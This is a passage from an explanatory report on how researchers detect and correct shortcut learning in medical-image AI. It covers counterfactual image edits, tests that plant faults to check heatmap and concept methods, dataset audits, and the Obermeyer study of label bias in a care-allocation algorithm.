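4. After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs in free text, the team grouped similar phrases into a list of attributes. The dermatologists used this list for the remaining pairs but could still add new terms.
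5. The team counted how often the dermatologists noted each attribute, and in which direction.

A set of twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours. For classifier *k*, attribute *a* and direction *d*, the score is

*s*(*k*, *a*, *d*) = (number of times a reader noted *a* in direction *d*) / (number of images × number of readers)

If one dermatologist notes pinker skin in the "malignant" image for 30 of 100 pairs and the other notes it for 20, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. If the score for pinker skin in the "benign" image is 0.10, the team classes pinkness as a malignant signal for that classifier, because 0.25 is more than twice 0.10. If neither score is more than twice the other, the team records no main direction.

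### What the classifiers responded to

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both image sources, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers also responded to several features of the surrounding skin, often in opposite directions:

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Use in diagnosing melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Established |
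| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Established |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Established |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Not in guidelines, but may reflect sun damage |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on photographs | None found |
| More textured surrounding skin | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | None found |
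| Pinker surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | None found; often an effect of lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant on photographs | None found |

ModelDerm's unusual response to dark lesions may be due to the lack of dermoscopic images in its training data. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the link between hair and the likelihood of melanoma was incorrect.

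The pairs also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team would have biopsied it for the same reason. It classified another as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a much less defensible reason.

Darker surrounding skin is a particular concern because a classifier that responds to it could be less accurate for patients with dark skin. But the generated images do not show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting. DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that different methods of changing image brightness to separate the two produced different results. A response to either skin tone or lighting could harm patients with dark skin, since camera manufacturers often tune exposure and colour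 to light skin.

A classifier's agreement with the dermatologists was a poor guide to its accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most closely about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. None of the five did well on a third dataset of 282 photographs with varied skin tones, which no developer could have used for training.

### From noticed differences to reliance

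The team could test one attribute, colour, directly. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 ISIC images by a fixed amount and recorded how the scores changed. Making an image pinker lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the generated pairs. This is strong evidence that both classifiers rely on colour, because the edit changes nothing else.

The test also showed that how often the dermatologists noted an attribute does not measure the size of its effect on a classifier. They noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shifts had their largest average effect on DeepDerm, lowering its score by 0.17. The frequency depends on how much the classifier relies on the attribute, how many images the attribute could apply to and how easily people notice it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on an attribute's direction but noted it at different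 rates.

Several attributes often change together in an image pair, and the pair does not show how much each contributes to the prediction. Suppose the "malignant" image has a darker lesion, which adds 3.0 to the log odds, and less hair, which adds 0.1. A dermatologist records both differences, and the audit counts them equally. The audit also cannot show whether hair matters only when the lesion is dark.

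Some of the changes may be too faint for physicians to see, yet neural networks can respond strongly to such patterns. If a score rises from 0.05 to 0.95 and the only visible difference is slightly pinker skin, the pinkness may account for all of the rise or very little of it. Making only the visible change would show how much it contributes, but the team had no reliable way to do this for some features. For example, they could not reliably add an atypical pigment network without altering anything else. The evidence is therefore weaker for skin texture and hair than for colour.

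The generator also limits what the audit can find. DeGrave notes that similar networks are poor at making large changes in shape, so these generators may rarely alter the size of a lesion even if a classifier relies on it. They would also rarely add features that are uncommon in the images, such as stitches. Screening may limit the audit further, since unusual original images are probably more likely to fail it for at least one of the five classifiers. Random variation in training seems to be a smaller problem, because retrained generators changed the same attributes.

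### Changing one attribute at a time

Google's researchers addressed the problem of combined changes with StylEx, a generator that describes each image by many separate settings. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied it to eight prediction tasks in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, using photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. They trained the generator to reproduce each image and the classifier's output for it, then raised and lowered one setting at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

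Software ranks each setting by the share of images in which it changes the predicted probability by more than 0.15, so people only have to interpret the highest-ranked settings. The team discarded settings that raised the prediction in some images and lowered it in others, because these often produced unrealistic images. This filter could also remove a real shortcut that has opposite effects in different patients.

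A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then reviewed the animated changes. Several matched known signs of disease, such as spoke-shaped clouding for cataracts and an enlarged left side of the heart for abnormal X-rays. Others pointed to how the data were collected:

- **Eyeliner** raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Low haemoglobin is more common in women, who also wear more eye make-up.
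- **X-ray exposure** affected whether the model called an X-ray abnormal, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The panel suspected portable machines, which produce more variable images and which staff use for sicker patients.
- **A pale ring around the cornea** lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. This was surprising because both become more common with age. The images came from an eye-screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy.

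In a model that predicted race from chest X-rays, higher collarbones lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken in a hospital bed, and the panel had expected more Black patients among these. But Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google summary with the same title, report that Black patients made up a smaller share of bedside X-rays than of standing ones, which fits the model's behaviour. Checking the racial mix makes the explanation more credible than one based on the images alone.

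Lang and colleagues caution that their method does not establish causes. The edits show that the classifier responds to the altered image, but not why the attribute is associated with the disease. Changing one setting may also change more than one visible feature. *TACE* (2024) reports that StylEx often changes the shape of an organ in medical images, which can create anatomy that matches no real condition. In some of Google's examples, the experts could see a change but could not describe or explain it.

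### Newer ways to make the images

Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, have since become a common alternative. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) uses classifiers to guide a diffusion model so that it adds or removes signs of disease while preserving the patient's blood vessels.

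*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lets the auditor type a finding, such as "right upper lobe mass", to add to a real chest X-ray. Like TCAV, it tests for a bias the auditor already suspects instead of searching for unknown ones. A radiologist and a radiology resident read 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six conditions the team went on to use, the two readers found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of cases. They saw no real X-rays for comparison, so these figures may be too high.

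Cooke and colleagues used the edits to test four existing X-ray models, and adding one condition changed the predictions for all the others. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the score for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. They concluded that the models use any sign of illness as a shortcut to other diagnoses.

Part of this effect may be correct detection. The generator also enlarged the heart, which was not part of the requested edit, in 92% of X-rays edited to show fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show other conditions. A perfect model would detect those enlarged hearts too. The evidence that the model relies on a shortcut is stronger for conditions that the physicians rarely saw in images that were not edited to show them.

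*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) describes a method that does not use a generator. It finds real images similar to the one under study, identifies the pixels that determine their classification, and copies part of those pixel values into the image under study. The result does not depend on what a generator has learned or on random sampling. But the copied pixels could create combinations that no scanner would produce, and a classifier's response to these may reveal little about its behaviour on images from patients.

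### Using the images to correct a model

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. In internal tests, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained on real X-rays alone. In external tests, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of six conditions. However, each edit added only one condition, and the new model learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction, tending to underestimate a second condition when another was present.

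Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method by Bender and colleagues, alters an image until the model changes its prediction. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If the model switches from "benign" to "malignant" because the skin became pinker, the teacher rejects the switch, and the method adds the pinker image to the training data with its original label, "benign". The model is then retrained, and the cycle repeats. The share of switches that the teacher accepts shows whether the model is improving, even when the ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

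The team tried this on 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, the structures that contain eggs, from a toxicity test. The model had to distinguish early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. But growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone would classify 82% of the images correctly. The correction raised the model's accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of size and stage, from 65.9% to 83.9%.

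On images of lymph-node tissue, where the hospital was a shortcut for predicting cancer, the same measure rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. A competing method reached 81.3% but, unlike this one, needed labels identifying the shortcut. The improvement depended heavily on the choice of generator. With three others, accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell to as low as 48.4%.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was another network, trained on data from which the researchers had removed the spurious correlation. A hospital with such data could train its classifier on them directly. The team tested a human teacher only on artificial images of grey squares, where the right answer is obvious. Physicians would have to judge thousands of medical images, some with changes they cannot see, and Bender and colleagues did not test how well physicians would do this.

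## How detection methods are tested against known faults

To measure how well a method detects shortcuts, researchers would need to compare its findings with a complete list of the model's shortcuts, and no real clinical model comes with one. The two dermatologists who studied image pairs from five skin-cancer classifiers described many suspicious features, but these may have been nearly all of the classifiers' shortcuts or only a few. False alarms are also hard to count, because showing that a model ignores a feature takes as much work as showing that it relies on one.

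Researchers create faults on purpose to test detection methods. They add an artefact to the training images of one class, train a model on those images, and check whether a detection method finds the artefact.

### Planting a fault and confirming it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave this design a precise form. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty group and trained a network to estimate the age group from the bones. The network could learn to look for the tag instead, but it might not. The team therefore measured its reliance with a spurious score:

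score = P(model predicts class *j* with the signal added | model predicted another class without it)

Class *j* is the class whose training images contained the signal. Suppose an auditor takes 100 X-rays that have no tag and that the model assigns to other age groups. The auditor pastes the tag onto each, and the model's prediction switches to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them. The score is 90/100 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, so this one would count as spurious. They called a model normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, which extends below the 0.85 threshold, so a firm classification would need more images.

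The cut-offs exclude every model that scores between 0.1 and 0.85, and many real shortcuts may fall in that range. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained models on chest X-rays and retinal scans, reversed the spurious correlation at test time, and found that reliance on the shortcut depended on how strong the correlation had been in training. A method that detects a tag responsible for almost every prediction might miss one that changes only borderline predictions. The score also counts only changes of class. If a tag raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 40% in every patient, the predicted class stays the same and the score is zero.

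### Heatmaps on X-rays with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues used 12,282 hand X-rays in five age groups, 5,778 knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three signals, each in separate models: the tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background.

The tests covered four kinds of heatmap. The gradient method shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.

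The team compared heatmaps with an index of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three main measures:

- **Known signal** compares the faulty model's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty and normal models' heatmaps of an image without the tag. A high value is bad, because a reviewer who sees only untagged images would notice nothing unusual.
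- **False alarm** compares the two models' heatmaps of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look faulty too.

Each cell gives the value for hand X-rays, then for knee X-rays:

| Method | Known signal, tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known signal, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.37, 0.32 | 0.51, 0.46 | 0.21, 0.13 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.33 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.20, 0.18 |
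| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.45 | 0.19, 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.66 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.13, 0.31 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag in images that contained one, but they almost completely missed the blur. Guided backpropagation looks best on the known tag and worst on the other two measures. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type barely respond to changes in a network's later layers. If so, guided backpropagation would produce much the same heatmap for any model.

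The most damaging result is the false alarms, which make a highlighted hospital tag poor evidence that the model uses it. The team also compared the normal model's heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. For SmoothGrad on knee X-rays, the similarity was 0.48 for the normal model and 0.49 for the model that relied on the tag. For the gradient method on dog photographs, the normal model scored higher (0.76) than the faulty one (0.71).

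The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored below 0.4, so the faulty model's heatmaps of untagged images differed from the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown signal. This is reasonable, because an auditor has no normal model for comparison, and a difference alone does not reveal its cause. But heatmaps from two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and the three measures don't account for this.

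### Concepts and training examples

The team also tested TCAV on the hand X-rays, using as concepts parts of the hand that a radiologist had marked, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they added the planted signal to the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only the parts of the hand, the scores for the faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so the results gave no sign that a concept was missing.

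Influence functions rank the training images by how much removing each one would change the model's error on a given test image. If the test image has a tag and the highest-ranked training images do too, a reviewer might suspect that the model relies on the tag, but someone has to choose a tagged test image first.

Methods that discover concepts automatically should avoid this problem. The team tested the first step of one such method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

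### Two hundred people and a dog-breed model

These measures do not show what a person would conclude from an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to assess models that identified dog breeds. Some participants knew about the possible spurious signals and others did not. They saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

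| Explanation | Normal model, signals unknown | Normal model, signals known | Faulty model, signals unknown | Faulty model, signals known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Participants who did not know about the signals gave it a median rating of 3 with any explanation and 4 without one, and the differences were statistically significant. With heatmaps or TCAV scores, they also rated it lower than the normal model. They seem to have sensed a problem without being sure enough to reject the model, and an undecided reviewer might not stop a hospital from using it.

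About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. They were not clinicians judging medical images, so the experiment cannot show whether a radiologist would be more likely to spot a misplaced emphasis on a hospital tag at once or to ignore it because X-rays so often carry tags.

### Information that people cannot see

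Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the three measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between types of explanation. They illustrated this with artificial heatmaps that were either ideal or pure noise. For a known signal, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so the measure hardly distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one. However, Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for random images. The two teams probably calculated the index differently, so the criticism may apply less strongly to the original figures.

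Cardozo's team replaced the human reviewer with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested it on the other 60 models. Its accuracy in this test is the Explainer Divergence Score. For any type of explanation, a score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

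The team tested this on two collections of artificial images of simple shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. Each cell gives the score for flat shapes, then for three-dimensional ones:

| Planted artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.57 |

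For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of artefact-free images from unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. They concluded that explanations contain a great deal of information about shortcuts that people cannot perceive.

This qualifies the earlier result but does not overturn it. The classifier had learned from 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound, and all the faulty ones relied on the same artefact. A hospital usually has one model and no such labels. The experiment shows that the information needed to detect a fault exists, at least for simple shapes, but not how an auditor could extract it when the fault is unfamiliar.

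### Clustered heatmaps when exceptions are rare

The April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared ways to find and correct shortcuts in five image collections, including lymph-node tissue and the rat follicles described in the previous section. In the lymph-node collection, the shortcut was a difference in colour between images from two hospitals. In the harsher version, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. With 1,000 images in total, each rare combination of hospital and tissue type had eight images for training and two for validation.

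The uncorrected model was 99.0% accurate on the validation images, which shared the same correlation. Its accuracy fell to 55.3% on a balanced test set, and to 9.2% for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis.

The team then used SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to identify which images contained the shortcut feature. It worked well for artificial images in which the shortcut was a bright or dark background. For the follicles, between 63% and 96% of the labels in each group were correct. In four of the nine dataset versions, including the harsher lymph-node one, the labels were too poor to use.

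One of these failures shows why these tests are hard to score. A few lymph-node images had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the hospital's colour. The team counted this as a failure because they were looking for the colour, but the bar also correlated with the diagnosis, which an auditor would want to know.

The good results also took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on maps of the heatmaps. They tried many settings. They also knew what the shortcut was, and doubted that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced the results.

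Many correction methods need the labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over the four combinations of diagnosis and shortcut. The figures in brackets use SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones. In the milder lymph-node version, only one diagnosis was strongly linked to a hospital.

| Method | Lymph nodes, harsher | Lymph nodes, milder | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
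| Retrain the last layer on equal groups (DFR) | 63.2 | 81.8 (77.5) | 82.7 (76.1) |
| Give more weight to groups with large errors (Group DRO) | 72.6 | 81.0 (77.0) | 79.2 (73.5) |
| Remove the shortcut's direction from the activations (P-ClArC) | 72.1 | 81.5 (76.5) | 76.6 (78.3) |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 81.3 | 75.1 (75.8) | 79.8 (68.8) |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

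Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not need the labels, did best in six of the nine dataset versions. One of the study's two authors helped develop the method, and its teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut. The method did not improve results on the milder lymph-node version. Small differences on the follicle images mean little, because the test set had only about 150 images.

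Detection errors carried over into the corrections. When the penalty method used SpRAy's labels, the follicle model was less accurate than it was without any correction. Choosing the best settings was also unreliable, because a group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%.

### What has changed since 2022

The methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested are now several years old. Newer methods examine the network's internals and can find some faults that heatmaps miss, such as the extra brightness that Pahde and colleagues detected and the chest drains that a sparse autoencoder helped to reveal, both described in earlier sections.

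These tests did not reproduce the hardest condition of the 2022 study, because both teams already knew about the artefact. The dermatologists who examined the skin-cancer classifiers did not know what to expect, but nobody had planted a fault for them to find. None of these teams planted a fault in a medical model, told clinicians nothing about it, and counted how many found it with the new methods. Such an experiment would also need models without a planted fault to measure false alarms.

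### Checking the model directly

An auditor who already suspects a feature can test it without any explanation method. The spurious score, for example, adds the artefact and counts the predictions that change. It identified the models that relied on blur, which the heatmaps could not do reliably. The comparison is unfair to the heatmaps in one respect, because the researchers already knew to add blur.

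Adding or removing an artefact works best when the edit is simple. Pasting a tag onto an X-ray is easy, but erasing a chest drain requires guessing what the tissue behind it looks like, and the model may respond to traces of the edit rather than to the missing drain. A control edit of similar size, such as the random patches in the COVID-19 study, helps to rule this out.

Testing a model at another hospital can reveal that it depends on something local, as happened with the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, even when no one suspects a particular shortcut. The test does not identify the cause, and it misses shortcuts that work at both hospitals. Accuracy may also fall because the patients are different or because doctors there label disease differently.

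Some features, such as a patient's age, cannot be pasted in or erased. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) changed how strongly a model encodes age. They added a second output that predicts age and trained the network to either improve or worsen this prediction. They trained 125 models for each task, using 25 settings with five random starts each. They then checked whether the models that encoded age more strongly were also less fair, meaning that their error rates varied more with the patient's age.

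For fluid around the lungs, the researchers repeated the test with different amounts of correlation in the training data. A negative correlation in the last column means models with less information about age were fairer.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
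| Deliberately biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.12, not significant |

The method responded as it should to a fault of known strength. The experiment also confirmed that how well a model encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the model is biased. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

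Brown and colleagues also found evidence that a model for detecting enlarged hearts used a shortcut based on race, and some of the fairer models were just as accurate as the original. For acne, they found no significant evidence of a shortcut, although patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it and the model was less accurate for older people. This negative result is weak because the correlation of −0.18 (*P* = 0.07) was close to the −0.22 (*P* = 0.02) that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for lung fluid.

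Shortcut testing evaluates a training method rather than a single finished model, and it does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It also requires records of the attribute and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably.

### Auditing the data before training

A developer can also check a dataset for potential shortcuts before training the model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, G-AUDIT, which scores every recorded attribute on two properties.

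Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. If *A* is the attribute and *Y* the diagnosis,

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the patients have a disease and a tag matches the diagnosis in 90% of images. Knowing the tag reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the utility is 0.53. If the tag matches in only 63% of images, the utility is about 0.05. (G-AUDIT also adjusts these values for chance.)

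Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. If the disease itself changes the image, the method trains a separate network for each diagnosis so that the networks cannot infer the attribute from signs of disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because the model must be able to detect the attribute and benefit from using it.

The team applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 skin images labelled benign or malignant:

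| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes describe how people collected the images rather than the patients. An image's original height remained detectable even after the team resized every image to the same size, probably because it reflects the type of camera or the clinic.

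Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a utility of only 0.05 could affect a model's performance. They planted a clearly visible mark with about the same utility, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since few real artefacts are perfectly visible and have a link to the diagnosis that reverses completely at another hospital.

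In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes marked missing values, such as a missing temperature. This finding is less informative than the one for images because these markers are already columns in the model's input. In a collection of clinical notes, medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks of identifying stigmatising language.

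An earlier version of the method was also tested on planted faults. *Data AUDIT* (2023) reports that, in a test with hundreds of trained models, it reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts. Heatmaps performed worst on such faults. But a dataset audit can score only recorded attributes, and it does not show whether a given model used the shortcut. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a valid sign of disease, which would also have high utility and detectability.

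### A ladder of evidence

These checks differ greatly in how much they can prove. For a suspected hospital tag, the evidence can be ordered from weakest to strongest:

| Step | Evidence | What it supports | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A heatmap of one image highlights the tag | A suspicion | Heatmaps also highlight tags that a model ignores |
| 2 | A global explanation shows the same pattern in many patients | A lead worth testing | The images may share something else |
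| 3 | The tag predicts the diagnosis in the training data, and a network can detect it | The model could have learned the shortcut | It may not have done so |
| 4 | Accuracy falls when the tag no longer predicts the diagnosis | The model probably relies on the tag or something linked to it | Other differences between the test sets may be responsible |
| 5 | Adding or removing only the tag changes the output in a representative sample, and a control edit does not | The tag has a causal effect on the output | The edit may be unrealistic |

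Step 1 is weak on mathematical as well as experimental grounds, since the impossibility theorem applies to integrated gradients and SHAP values for a single patient. An auditor who already suspects the tag can go straight to step 5, as the lower steps are useful mainly for finding features to suspect.

The last step can substantially change a conclusion, as it did for the black frames and rulers in Mikołajczyk and colleagues' skin images. Both reached step 2 when the team clustered heatmaps, but at step 5 only the frames had a larger average effect than the control edit.

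## Where clinical knowledge is needed, and where it fails

Adding an artefact to an image and measuring the change in a model's score can show that the model relies on the artefact, but judging whether it should takes clinical knowledge. A clinician can make that judgement when the explanation shows the dependence plainly. Clinical knowledge helps much less when the fault lies in the label the model learned to predict, because the explanation can then look medically sensible, or when the model responds to a signal that no clinician can see.

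### The same feature can be right or wrong

Whether a chest drain is a valid feature depends on how the model is used. Suppose a model for collapsed lungs only detects drains. In a hospital's archive, 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and so do 5 of 900 other patients. The model finds 80% of the collapsed lungs in the archive, and 94% of the patients it flags have one. A researcher who only wants to count past cases could reasonably use it. In an emergency department, where doctors X-ray patients before inserting a drain, the same model would miss every collapsed lung. On a ward where doctors X-ray treated patients to see whether the lung has re-expanded, every patient has a drain, so the model would flag them all, including those who had recovered.

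A model's use of pacemakers is harder to judge. People with pacemakers have heart disease, which often enlarges the heart, so the link between pacemakers and enlarged hearts probably holds at most hospitals. But a radiologist can measure the heart's size on the image, and a model that raises its score because of a pacemaker will give too many false alarms for patients with a pacemaker and a normal-sized heart. Bell and Wang found researchers giving different reasons for calling a correlation spurious, and those reasons conflict here. The link probably generalises, but it is irrelevant to measuring the heart, and a radiologist would not use it. If the model instead predicts who will need hospital treatment for heart failure next year, a cardiologist would also consider the pacemaker, so making the model ignore it would discard valid information.

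A surgeon's ink mark beside a mole indicates that a doctor found it suspicious. Photos that people take at home with a phone app don't have these marks, so a model that relies on ink loses that information. In a clinic where surgeons mark moles before photographing them, the model could be accurate, but a high score would partly reflect the surgeon's own opinion. A surgeon who took it as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice. Photographing the mole before marking it would avoid this problem.

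In each of these cases, it helps to ask whether the feature will be present, and mean the same thing, when someone needs the model's output. The drain and the ink may be absent. A pneumonia patient's history of asthma would still be on record, but if the hospital acted on the model, the patient might not receive the intensive care that made asthma look protective. Answering the question requires knowledge of how the hospital works as well as of disease.

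### A sensible explanation of the wrong label

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that helps American health systems decide which patients need extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply programs like it to about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

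The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses could understate illness in people who see doctors less often, so the team also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

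The program did not use race as an input. The fault was that it predicted next year's medical costs instead of illness. If *R* is the risk score and *Y* the outcome of interest, the team's test for an absence of bias is

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

The program roughly passes when *Y* is cost but fails when *Y* is the number of chronic illnesses. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are. The team suggests that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

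A global explanation would probably have looked reasonable, because the inputs included age, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, and a doctor would expect most of these to predict a patient's needs. The prominence of past costs might have led somebody to ask about the label. A more reliable check is to look up what the label records and compare the scores with a separate measure of illness, as the team did.

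The researchers trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes, and the choice of label made a large difference. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Even 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, so the better label probably removed only part of the gap.

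Doctors who saw the scores alongside the patients' records did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so doctors could not correct every score, but their knowledge of individual patients did not make up for the wrong label.

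### Signals that radiologists cannot see

Radiologists generally believe that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on images from other sources. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

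The team then tested whether patient characteristics or the source of the images could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the networks given the images. Removing bone density information barely changed the result, as did using images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment.

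The signal was also spread through the image. In most cases, one-ninth of an X-ray was almost as informative as the whole. The networks still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. When the researchers covered the areas that heatmaps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. A clinician would have learned very little from those heatmaps about how the networks recognised race.

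Experience in reading X-rays does not seem to solve this. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, tried to identify the sex, age and race of patients from 480 X-rays. A general-purpose X-ray model encoded more of this information than the radiologists could identify.

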